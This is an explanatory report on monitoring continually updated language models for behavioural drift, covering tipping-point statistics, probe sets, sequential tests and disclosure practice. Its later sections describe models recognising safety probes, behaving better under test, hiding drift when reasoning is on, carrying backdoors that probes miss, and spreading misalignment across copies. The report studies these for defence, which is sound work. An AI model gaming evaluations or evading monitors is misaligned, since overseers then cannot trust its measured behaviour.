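dx = −r x dt + s dB

Here dB is a random push. In a short time dt, the pull reduces the variance V by 2rV dt and the pushes add s² dt. The variance settles where the two are equal:

V = s² / (2r)

The autocorrelation, which is the correlation between x now and x one time unit later, is e^(−r), because that fraction of any displacement remains after the pull has acted for one time unit. If r falls from 1 to 0.25, the variance quadruples from 0.5s² to 2s², and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.78. As r falls towards zero, which it reaches at the tipping point, the system drifts further from rest and takes longer to return. This is called critical slowing down.

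For the pharmacy's assistant, x could be how far the refusal rate on one question is from its usual level at each checkpoint, and r would be how quickly later updates undo a chance shift. The theory therefore concerns fluctuations between checkpoints. It gives no direct reason to expect more within-input spread, because sampling an answer doesn't change the weights unless the model then trains on that answer.

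The warning depends on three conditions. First, the system must approach the tipping point slowly enough for its fluctuations to settle along the way.

Second, the noise must be steady, since doubling s² doubles the variance even if r stays the same. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, notes that slowly growing noise can produce an almost perfect upward trend in variance with no tipping point ahead. His method therefore checks whether the variance rises along a straight line or along the accelerating curve expected near a tipping point. Variance grows as one over the square root of the remaining distance near the most familiar kind of tipping point, where the resting state disappears, and as one over the distance near several other kinds. Covering three quarters of the distance would double the variance in the first case and quadruple it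 in the others.

In 100 simulations of one system, the method always raised the alarm before the tipping point. Its estimates of where that point lay were less reliable, and those made at the earliest alarms were much too close. The method also needs a lot of data. Masuda took 100 measurements at each of up to 50 stages. If each checkpoint supplied one measurement, a developer who released a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor does, would need three weeks for one stage and almost three years for all 50.

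Third, the pull must weaken before the change. The post *early warning signals for capabilities during training* compares two kinds of transition. In one, the valley that holds the system gradually flattens, so r falls and fluctuations grow. In the other, a second valley becomes more favourable while the first stays steep, and the system jumps to it without warning. A single large disturbance can also throw a system out of a steep valley.

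Rising variance also doesn't indicate a coming tipping point if nothing in the new training data corrects the behaviour. In that case, r is zero from the start and random changes accumulate, so the variance grows with every update either way.

### Many questions at one checkpoint

Waiting for hundreds of checkpoints is impractical, so a tester might prefer to measure many questions at once. Ecologists do something similar when they compare many patches of land in a single snapshot. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, works out what such a snapshot reveals when the units differ from one another and influence each other through a network:

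expected variance across units = fixed differences + fluctuations

Only the fluctuations can grow without limit near a tipping point. The fixed differences stay finite, but they can rise or fall as the model approaches that point and so hide the growth in fluctuations that would warn of it.

Applying this to a language model means treating the questions in a probe set as the units. This is only an analogy, because Masuda's units act on each other directly, while questions affect each other only through the model's shared weights.

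Suppose the assistant refuses forbidden questions 90% of the time and ordinary ones 10% of the time, and the probe set contains equal numbers of each. The fixed difference between the two kinds of question contributes 0.16 to the variance in refusal rates across the set. Random shifts since the last few updates add 0.0025. Later, the refusal rate on forbidden questions falls to 80%, and the variance of the random shifts quadruples to 0.01.

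| | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed differences | 0.1600 | 0.1225 |
| Fluctuations | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| Variance across questions | 0.1625 | 0.1325 |
| Variance after subtracting each question's baseline | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

The raw variance falls even though the fluctuations have grown. Subtracting each question's earlier average removes the original differences between questions and reveals the rise. If the baseline comes from a single earlier checkpoint, the variance after subtraction is the variance of the paired changes.

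Subtracting the baseline does not remove differences that develop after it. In the example, 0.0025 of the later figure comes from the lasting drop on forbidden questions. A model that is learning as intended will also move away from its baseline by different amounts on different questions, so the corrected variance can rise even when there is no danger. Errors in measuring the baseline also add to the corrected variance, but averaging several early checkpoints reduces them.

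Masuda identifies two further limits. First, if a fluctuation moves every unit by the same amount, the variance across units does not change. If a model became more reluctant by the same amount on every question, only its average would show it. Second, close to a tipping point, one shared fluctuation dominates all the units, so adding more units no longer makes the variance estimate more precise. The standard deviation of the measured variance approaches 1.4 times its average, however many units there are. A tester with 10,000 questions would still need about 50 independent snapshots to reduce that ratio to 20%, and successive checkpoints become less independent as recovery slows.

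An alternative is to follow each unit over time and average the variances. *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals* (Yu, MacLaren and Masuda, 2025) reports that this worked better than using the covariances between units. For one chain of four units, the best pair of variances distinguished a system near its tipping point from one far away with a score of 7.77. Adding the covariance between those two units lowered the score to 6.84.

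### The record in other sciences

Critical slowing down has appeared in controlled experiments and in some natural systems, but Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, point out that many real systems have changed state without it. They also describe how the variance can fall before a switch. If a valley narrows while its depth stays the same, its walls get steeper. Halving the width quadruples r and cuts the variance to a quarter, but the edge is closer and the system escapes four times as fast.

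One study simulated 5,000 animal populations that were losing territory and would die out if their numbers fell too low. As the territory shrank, the variance and autocorrelation dropped by more than half. Someone relying on critical slowing down, which predicts that both rise before a collapse, would have concluded that the populations were becoming more stable, but all of them died out. Falling variance is also unreliable as a general alarm, because variance also falls when a system returns to equilibrium more strongly and really is becoming safer.

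Epilepsy provides a test on real data. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, analysed 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 people, covering 105 seizures. They compared the variance and autocorrelation in the four hours before seizures with those in the rest of each recording, then repeated the comparison with shuffled seizure times to see how large a difference could arise by chance.

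About one in seven recording sites passed this test, but most of those showed speeding up. After checks for uneven electrode placement, only two or three people showed slowing down, at 1% to 2% of their sites. Both measures also followed a strong daily rhythm, so a rise before a seizure could just reflect the time of day. A language model's users might create similar cycles if they ask about work on weekdays and hobbies at weekends.

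Researchers still disagree about whether critical slowing down precedes seizures. *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System* (2024) cites a 2020 paper in *Nature Communications* that presents it as a biomarker of seizure risk. Wilkat and colleagues suggest that biased data selection may explain some of the conflicting results.

Studying only systems that changed suddenly can make a poor warning signal look good. Suppose ten of 1,000 updates come just before a sudden change, and the variance rises before eight of those ten. In a study of only those ten, the signal would appear to detect 80% of sudden changes. If the variance also rises before a fifth of the other 990 updates, there will be 198 false alarms, and only about 4% of all alarms will come before a sudden change. Statisticians call confusing these two percentages the prosecutor's fallacy.

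A fair test needs many comparable systems, including periods without sudden changes. *Interpretable early warnings using machine learning in an online game-experiment* (2026) uses Reddit's r/place, where millions of users drew on a shared canvas and rapidly replaced thousands of drawings with others. The paper's warning system combines several measures specific to the game.

### Sudden changes in neural network training

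The best-studied sudden change in training is grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, starts to solve new ones. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) looks for a signal in the weights. Xu updated the same network on two batches of training examples in both orders, A then B and B then A. The commutator defect is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, divided by the product of the sizes of the two steps. It is zero if the order makes no difference, and it grows as the loss becomes more curved.

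Xu counted the signal as present once the defect exceeded both a fixed minimum and ten times its starting level. He counted a network as having grokked once its accuracy on new examples was at least 98% on three tests in a row.

| Task | Runs in which the signal came first | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modular arithmetic (earlier work) | Not given as a count | 600 to 1,600 steps |
| SCAN, turning commands into actions | 11 of 12 that grokked | Longer in slower runs |
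| Dyck, tracking the depth of nested brackets | 15 of 15 that grokked | Longer in slower runs |

For SCAN, Xu fitted the lead as 0.149 × T^1.18, where T is the number of steps until grokking. A run that groks after 1,700 steps would have a lead of about 970 steps. But for any run longer than about 39,000 steps, the formula gives a lead longer than the run itself, and the slowest run took about 115,000. The formula therefore describes the trend but would not work as a forecast for slow runs. In those runs the signal appeared in the first 3% to 10% of training, so a developer could infer from it that a change was likely but could hardly predict when it would happen.

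Some evidence suggests that the defect helps cause grokking. Suppressing the related part of the updates delayed or prevented grokking in all three tasks. Amplifying the defect sped up grokking by about 32% on SCAN and 50% on Dyck, but had no effect on arithmetic. Another candidate signal, based on how the path of the weights spreads out, came before grokking in two tasks but after it on SCAN, so a signal that works on some tasks can fail on others.

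These experiments support early warning in general more than critical slowing down, which predicts a flatter valley and larger fluctuations in behaviour. Xu measured rising curvature instead. His networks had at most 1.5 million weights, and only two runs in the SCAN and Dyck sweeps failed to grok, too few to estimate the rate of false alarms.

Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, use a method closer to the original theory. They measure the model's loss on each example in a probe set at regular intervals and compute the covariance matrix of these losses over a sliding window of training steps. Its eigenvalues give the sizes of the independent patterns of fluctuation in the losses. Their main signal, the spectral heat capacity, is the variance of these eigenvalues. For example, it is zero if four patterns each have size 1, but 2.43 if the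 losses mostly move together and the sizes are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

The idea is that a new skill affects many examples at once, so their losses may begin to move together before the skill works. Hennick and Corlouer prove that this signal gives early warning of transitions in which the valley flattens. They tested it on simple linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads (parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns) and emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in a narrow area makes it misbehave elsewhere. Emergent misalignment is a useful safety test for early warning because Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that it can set in suddenly during fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter.

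*Early warning signals for capabilities during training* reports that the method detected the transitions early in essentially all of these settings without tuning. But the post does not give lead times in steps. Almost all the experiments also used transitions whose location was already known, so they do not show how often the signal would rise during uneventful training. One reader asked whether gradual learning would also trigger the signal. It could, because losses that fall together at a steady pace also produce one dominant eigenvalue.

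*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) measured how long a language model's generated text took to settle into a steady pattern of word types. At some sampling temperatures, this time began to increase after roughly 100 training steps, at the same stage as the transition, so the increase gave no advance warning.

*Feature Lottery?* (2026) switched an image model to very small batches partway through training. After 25 batches, a measure of the model's distance from a theoretical tipping point clearly separated this run from a normal one (6.98 versus 6.48 on a logarithmic scale), while the difference in loss was still within ordinary noise. The altered model later became better at grouping similar images, so a monitor that treated every such early signal as a danger would have stopped a useful change.

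### Learning rates and training noise

Training also tends to break the condition of steady noise. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature h, an update with learning rate η pulls a weight back in proportion to ηh. The random choice of training examples pushes it by an amount proportional to ηg, where g is the noise in the gradient. Putting these into the formula for the variance gives

V ≈ (ηg)² / (2ηh) = ηg² / (2h)

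The learning rate and the gradient noise therefore affect the variance as directly as the curvature does. The table shows three changes that each double the variance, starting from a variance of 1 and a pull of r = 0.5 between checkpoints.

| Change | Variance | Autocorrelation between checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.61 |
| Half the curvature | 2 | 0.78 |
| Twice the learning rate | 2 | 0.37 |
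| Half the batch size | 2 | 0.61 |

Only the first of these changes brings the system closer to a tipping point. Autocorrelation distinguishes them here, but it can fail when several things change together. If the curvature halves while the learning rate doubles, the variance quadruples and the autocorrelation stays at 0.61, as would happen if the training data had become noisier. Hennick and Corlouer's signal has a similar weakness, because doubling the variance of all the losses would quadruple the spectral heat capacity unless the tester rescaled the matrix first.

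Developers often raise the learning rate at the start of a training run and lower it later, so a model trained in many runs goes through this cycle repeatedly. Recovery may also depend on the stage of training. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier research in which temporarily corrupted data did permanent damage early in training, but similar corruption later had reversible effects.

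Continual learning can also violate the condition that the model approaches the change slowly. When image classifiers switch to a new task, their accuracy on old ones can collapse within a few steps, and the effect of training on one input on the outputs for others changes abruptly. A developer who starts training on a new kind of request changes the training objective all at once, so fluctuations measured before the switch may not predict what follows.

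Some changes that look sudden involve no tipping point. For instance, a steady fall in the log-odds of a refusal barely changes a refusal rate of 99% at first, then brings it down quickly. Fluctuations in the rate would grow because the rate would become more sensitive to the log-odds. Between 99% and 93%, its variance would increase about 40-fold even if the pull did not weaken. This rise would give some useful warning, but tracking the log-odds would reveal the decline sooner.

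No published study appears to have tested whether critical slowing down precedes a sudden change in a language model that keeps being updated. *Early warning signals for capabilities during training* gives a hypothetical example of continual learning, in which an assistant in an emergency department keeps learning through the flu season and begins to blame too many symptoms on respiratory illness. Its average accuracy stays high because most patients do have respiratory illnesses, but it becomes worse at recognising rare heart and neurological cases. If that decline were gradual, critical slowing down would give no warning, because there would be no tipping point.

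## Building a monitor from spread, and how it can fail

A monitor can be useful even if the model is not approaching a tipping point. By comparing each new checkpoint with earlier ones on a probe set, it can reveal changes that have already happened but don't show up in the average.

### Choosing the probes

The pharmacy's testers might write 400 questions in four groups of 100: forbidden requests, harmless requests that sound suspicious, ordinary questions, and questions in the style of the latest training data. They would include the last group because a model may misbehave only on prompts that resemble its training. Asking each question ten times produces 4,000 answers per checkpoint. A company that trained a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor does, would need nearly 20,000 answers a day. It could save money by running part of the set after each update and the whole set once a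 week.

Each group needs its own score. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not move. But on questions about whether the model would take more resources or power than its task needed, the share of acceptable answers fell by about 18 points. Because one of seven behaviours could show a large drop by chance, Kaplan then wrote new questions about this one and found a drop of 12 points.

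*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small manual comparison of Claude models. Database and login code stayed stable between versions, while outputs for tasks that required structured data changed much more. One database function passed every test on one day and failed a test the next, supposedly with the same model. The paper suggests that the provider may have silently changed its infrastructure, but random variation between attempts could also explain a single failure.

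A fixed probe set allows paired comparisons, but it gradually stops resembling what users ask. *RADE* (2026) therefore recommends testing every update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. For the persistent set, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small set of core tasks and past failures that developers rerun whenever the model, prompt templates or underlying documents change substantially.

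### Storing a baseline and testing for change

Before the first update, the testers run the whole set twice on the released checkpoint and store the answers, the sampling settings and the judge's instructions. The two runs show how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. On the questions about resources and power, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 points, so a monitor with a 3-point threshold would often raise false alarms.

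*RADE* suggests measuring change simply as the share of requests on which two versions produce different outcomes, such as answering or refusing. Sampling noise inflates this measure too. If a model has a 10% chance of answering any request harmfully, two of its answers to the same request will differ in whether they are harmful in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, even without an update.

A permutation test can separate real changes from this noise. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses one to compare token probabilities, and the same method works for the variance of the paired changes. For each question, the testers pool the ten old answers with the ten new ones and split them at random into two groups of ten. They then calculate the variance of the paired changes as if the two groups came from the two checkpoints. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of variances to expect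 if the update had no effect. If the real variance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the update has probably changed some answers.

The testers should compare each checkpoint with the released one as well as with the previous one. If every update lowers the refusal rate on forbidden requests by half a percentage point, no single drop will stand out from the noise, but after 50 updates the rate will have fallen by 25 points.

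People building a monitor also need to know how small a change it could detect. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, the size of change that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the minimum was about 3 points for a model that already gave acceptable answers about 95% of the time. For models with more varied answers, it was between 6.5 and 11 points. Halving the minimum takes four times as many questions. Improving the judge would help little, because it caused only 2% to 16% of the variability.

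If a test detects no change, the testers should report how large a change it could have missed. In one of Kaplan's comparisons, the 95% interval for the change in answers about resources and power ran from −3.2 to +1.4 points, which rules out a large shift. The same comparison used only 35 harmful requests, with a minimum detectable drift of nearly 15 points. Harmful answers to those requests could rise by ten points without the test finding a significant change.

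### What each pattern leaves open

The table lists some patterns that could appear after an update and possible explanations for each. The mean and both kinds of spread are calculated from a yes/no behaviour score. Testers can estimate input dependence from the answers themselves, for instance by cross-scoring.

| Mean | Between-input spread | Within-input spread | Input dependence | Explanations still open |
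| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | No change; a swap in which questions the model refuses; a change on requests outside the probe set |
| Steady | Falls | Rises | Falls | Worse discrimination between kinds of request; a higher sampling temperature |
| Steady | Rises | Falls | Rises | Better discrimination; failures concentrated on a few prompts; a lower temperature |
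| Near 0 or 1 | Falls | Falls | Falls | Refusal of everything; one fixed answer; garbled text |
| Near 1 for correctness | Falls | Falls | Steady or rises | A new skill; memorised probes; better behaviour only during tests |
| Moves toward 0.5 | Rises | Rises | Either | A shift on all requests; a large change on one kind of request |

The paired changes would expose the swap in the first row, but someone has to read the answers to resolve most of the other ambiguities. The testers should first ask the flagged questions again, because the most extreme changes are partly due to chance. They should then check whether the temperature, the instructions to the model or the judge has changed. Further probes can then distinguish lost knowledge from a new reluctance to answer.

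It helps if developers decide in advance which results will stop the updates. They might restore an earlier checkpoint after a confirmed rise of more than two points in harmful answers, but if ordinary answers change without explanation, they might only pause learning until someone has read them. Developers will be reluctant to restore a checkpoint after a weak alarm, because they would also lose anything useful the model had learned since it was saved.

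### Fifty false alarms

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. If testers test 20 statistics after each of 50 harmless updates, they should expect 50 false alarms from the 1,000 tests. If the statistics are independent, about 32 of the 50 updates (64%) will trigger at least one. Staff who have to investigate that many harmless updates will probably start to ignore the monitor.

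The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. The chance of even one false alarm in the whole series is then at most 5%, but each test must reach a level of 0.005%. Detecting the same change as often as before takes about three times as many questions. If the testers choose two or three main statistics in advance, they need far fewer extra questions, and they can still use the other statistics to investigate an alarm.

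Some monitors can tolerate a few false alarms as long as most alarms are real. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) discusses methods that limit the expected share of false findings when auditors test many behaviours. One of them, e-BH, uses e-values, which measure evidence of a change and average at most 1 if nothing has changed. With 20 statistics and a 5% limit on the expected share of false findings, e-BH requires an e-value of 400 to flag a single statistic, but 40 each to flag ten.

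*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that the average of several e-values is also a valid e-value, even if the statistics are related. A tester can therefore combine 20 statistics without further correction. But averaging dilutes a change that appears in only one statistic. If one statistic has an e-value of 100 and the other 19 have values of 1, the average is about 6, well short of the 20 needed for an alarm at the 5% level.

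### Tests that allow repeated checking

Ordinary significance tests assume the sample size is fixed in advance. Someone who checks the result after every batch and stops at the first significant one will get false alarms far more often than the intended 5% of the time. Sequential tests keep the false-alarm rate under control even with constant checking.

One kind of monitor tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the new checkpoint is more harmful than the old one. For each prompt, the gambler's money grows by 40% if only the new checkpoint gives a harmful answer, shrinks by 40% if only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. If the two checkpoints are equally harmful, gains and losses balance on average, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check the total as often as they like and raise the alarm if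 it reaches £20.

If the old checkpoint gives harmful answers 5% of the time and the new one 20%, and they fail independently, the gambler would typically reach £20 after about 70 prompts. A rise from 5% to 10% would take about 330 prompts at the same stakes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the general rule for its own method, which is expected to detect more harmful changes sooner. Raising the alarm threshold delays detection, a trade-off that *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as central to monitoring deployed models.

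Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a test of this kind in which a small neural network learns from earlier batches how to bet. They removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning, saved ten checkpoints of each, and scored the toxicity of the checkpoints' answers. For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

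A continually updated model is supposed to change, so a test for any change would soon become useless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should ignore benign shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise tests whether the average error since deployment has exceeded the original error by more than a chosen tolerance.

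Richter and colleagues add a tolerance, ε, by dividing the gambler's money by e^ε after every prompt. With ε = 0.02, detecting the rise from 5% to 20% would take about 130 prompts instead of 70. In one experiment, they set the tolerance to match the effect of changing the model's sampling settings. The test still identified all five versions of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks.

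The test compares the distribution of scores over all prompts, without matching them prompt by prompt, so it can miss a change in which prompts get which scores. In the pharmacy's case, 20% of answers are refusals before and after the swap, so the distribution is the same and no amount of data would trigger an alarm. The testers can avoid this by running a separate test on each group of questions, or by scoring whether the assistant responded correctly instead of whether it refused. The share of correct responses falls from 100% to 80%.

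### Rare requests

A probe set can also miss a change because it contains none of the affected requests. If a change affects 0.1% of requests, 1,000 randomly chosen requests have about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of including none of the affected ones. Testers would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one.

A test may miss the problem even if it includes an affected request. Suppose one request in 1,000 is affected, and the model misbehaves on a quarter of attempts at those requests. A test of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, with one attempt each, would miss the problem about 78% of the time. An assistant that handles a million requests a day would receive about 1,000 affected requests and misbehave on about 250 of them.

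A statistical test can't detect a change that appears only on prompts missing from the test set. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors, in which a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular trigger. If testers can guess which kinds of request are at risk, they can add 50 prompts of that kind. Users' complaints, recent training data and past failures are good places to look for them.

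This search can make ordinary statistical tests invalid, because the tester chooses groups that already look bad. For example, a tester might notice one odd answer about pregnancy and then ask 30 more questions on the subject. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests that remain valid when auditors choose both the groups and the sampling as they go. Auditors can use these tests to follow up a suspicion, but someone still has to suspect the right group first.

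### Detecting a change through an API

Many businesses use models through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. They can't see the weights and may not know when the provider changes something. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

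*Model Equality Testing* (2024) samples answers to the same prompts from the API and from a reference model, then tests whether they come from the same distribution. Chauvin and colleagues make such comparisons cheaper by looking for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first words of the answer are almost exactly tied. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so a model that used to answer sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no" starts to give only one of them.

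They tested the method on nine open models of up to 9 billion weights, after changes such as fine-tuning, deleting weights and adding random noise. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher change score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. They calculated the costs for hourly checks over a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | ROC AUC | Cost per year |
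| --- | --- | --- |
| Border inputs | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | 0.61 | about $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | 0.88 | $67 |

After a single step of fine-tuning, the border inputs gave an ROC AUC of 0.87. AUC summarises performance across all false-alarm rates, whereas a daily monitor needs a low one, so 0.87 is not the monitor's detection rate. With three new answers to one prompt, a model still tied between two words would give the same word all three times in a quarter of cases. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged over five prompts, and in their study of commercial services they counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

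That study followed 53 services for 23 days and flagged changes in eight. In one of the eight, the change matched a public announcement that Together AI had replaced one Mistral model with another. The true number of changes is unknown, so the study doesn't show how many the method missed.

A border input shows that something changed but not whether the change matters. It would raise an alarm after nearly every scheduled update to a model. It is more useful between announced updates, when a customer expects the model to stay the same and could respond to an alarm by running the full probe set.

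### Forecasting how a system will learn

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two tools for systems that adapt separately to each user, where testing every update is impractical. The first is a trajectory sandbox, in which evaluators put many copies of a system through long simulated histories before release. Some histories follow a script, some use simulated users who react to the system's answers, and some let the system choose its own next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch off learning and test each copy's capabilities and propensities.

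The second tool is a forecasting monitor. Each sandbox history provides examples of a system's state, the interactions that followed and the resulting behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest training a model on these examples to predict how a deployed copy will change. The pharmacy could then learn that a copy whose users often object to refusals is likely to become too permissive within a month, and intervene before it does. The monitor should report the uncertainty of its forecasts and flag copies that are becoming hard to predict.

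The proposal is an argument for a system that has not been tested. The nearest existing example it cites predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context, while the weights stay fixed.

They also describe two obstacles. One is chaos, in which small differences between two copies grow exponentially, so two customers with almost identical histories could end up with very different assistants. If the difference doubles with every update, an initial error of 0.1% exceeds 10% after seven updates. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only three or four updates.

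The other obstacle is that learning may settle into any of several stable states. An assistant whose users reward caution may become steadily more cautious, while one that starts slightly more permissive may attract users who make it more permissive still. If all the simulated histories lead to the cautious state, the sandbox provides no information about the permissive one.

Sandbox results can show that a problem exists but cannot rule it out. If 300 simulated histories all end well, the true rate of bad outcomes could still be about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Among a million users, that would be about 10,000 unsafe copies. This bound applies only if real users resemble the simulated ones, and attackers will try to behave differently.

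Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to choose learning methods that are easier to predict. Some update rules are contractive, meaning that differences between copies shrink with each update. Developers could also limit how much experience a copy accumulates, or install circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. The system is allowed to keep learning so that it can learn about its user, and some of these choices would limit that.

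### Hidden drift and recognised probes

A probe set can give reassuring results because of how testers run it. Kaplan's main model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before answering or answer immediately. The table compares models trained on partly harmful medical advice with one trained only on correct advice. The first two result columns show the change in acceptable answers about resources and power, and the last two show how often the models gave harmful medical advice.

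| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning, in points | Change without reasoning, in points | Harmful advice with reasoning | Harmful advice without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

A tester who used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have found almost no change until harmful advice made up most of the training data. Testing both settings is an easy precaution, because operators sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and the drift would then reach users. Measurements of the model's internal activations rose steadily with the share of harmful advice, in line with its behaviour without reasoning. These results come from separate fine-tuning runs on one small model, so they do not show whether reasoning also hides drift that builds up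 over many updates.

A model may also learn to recognise the probes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that its hypothetical coding assistant could learn to associate formal wording and systematic questioning with safety tests, and become more cautious. A model that trains on its test conversations could also learn the expected answers. Every statistic from the probe set would then look steady or improve, regardless of how the model behaved with real users.

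Testers can reduce the risk that the assistant learns the probes by running them on a copy that cannot learn and keeping the answers out of the training data. They can also add new questions of the same kinds. If the assistant gives harmful answers to 2% of the old forbidden questions and 9% of the new ones, and the released checkpoint gave them at similar rates on both sets, the assistant has probably learned the old set. Testers can run each new question on the saved released checkpoint to get a baseline, so they can still make paired comparisons after changing the probes.

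Kaplan looked for signs that the model recognised the probes as tests by asking two judges how much each probe resembled a test. The most test-like probes drifted no less than the others, which suggests that recognition did not distort the results, but Kaplan could not rule out such distortion. Kaplan also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

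Monitors for real conversations have a related problem, because developers set their thresholds on an old checkpoint. Suppose a monitor flags the most unusual 1% of the assistant's reasoning at release. If the assistant later adopts a new style, the monitor might flag 10% without any increase in harm. Raising the threshold until the monitor flags 1% again would stop the false alarms, but might also hide real misbehaviour. The developer needs labelled examples from the new checkpoint to distinguish misbehaviour from a harmless change in style, just as answer sets need new thresholds for each task.

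### What developers report about successive versions

Developers publish many safety results, but outsiders often can't tell which version of a model the results apply to. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and terms of service of nine companies that offer their own models through an API.

| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| Publish safety results as numbers | 7 |
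| Compare safety between versions | 6 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 |
| Identify the exact version tested, in a form users can call | 1 |
| Let outsiders verify that the tested version is the one in use | 0 |

Only Anthropic identified the exact version it tested, and only in part. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes the model's safety tests, states that the evaluations used the final released version, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports changes in refusals and safety relative to Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores without specifying which dated version they describe. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so some judgements could be disputed.

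These comparisons are between major releases, but the model behind a name can change more often. Abraham and Bucknall found ten documented releases behind DeepSeek's name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months. Outside testing could cover the releases in between, but six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure. A large change in capabilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a smaller drift across a large set of prompts would require updated documents, and a change to parts such as the system prompt or safety filters would require a notice. The thresholds are only illustrative. Companies might optimise their models for the chosen prompts, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or giving trusted outsiders secret ones.

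Company risk reports rarely consider how a model's behaviour might change during deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how a harmful tendency could start in a few copies of a model and spread to others through shared code, memory files or the internet. Among the reports it reviews, only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos explicitly discusses this, while the documents for Gemini 3.1, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.1 and Muse Spark do not. Anthropic is reassured mainly because it considers Mythos not good enough at stealthy long-term planning. Redwood Research largely agrees but expects this to change soon. It also objects that Anthropic's overall assessment treats the model's motivations at the start of deployment as representative of the whole period.

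Much policy work still treats continual learning as a future concern. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour through malicious users or accidental loss of safety training. It suggests monitoring after deployment but says that much will depend on how developers implement continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a limit on how far a model may drift from its evaluated state before it is automatically re-evaluated, but acknowledges that nobody has fully developed such limits.

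### Whether direct tests are enough

A sceptic could argue that the spread statistics are unnecessary. The pharmacy can find out whether its assistant explains how to forge prescriptions by asking it to. Separate averages for forbidden and ordinary questions would reveal the swap immediately. These averages are easy to understand and suggest a remedy, whereas a change in variance has several possible explanations, and each extra statistic adds false alarms.

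This is a good argument against using spread as a substitute for direct tests. But separate averages work only if the testers have chosen the right groups. If the assistant started refusing some questions about children's medicines and stopped refusing just as many about cold remedies, the average for ordinary questions would stay the same. The paired changes would show the swap even if nobody had separated the two subjects.

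Repeated attempts at each prompt also show whether failures are concentrated on a few prompts or spread over all of them, which can't be determined from a single attempt per prompt. Nearly all the extra compute goes into generating the repeated answers, since calculating the statistics takes very little.

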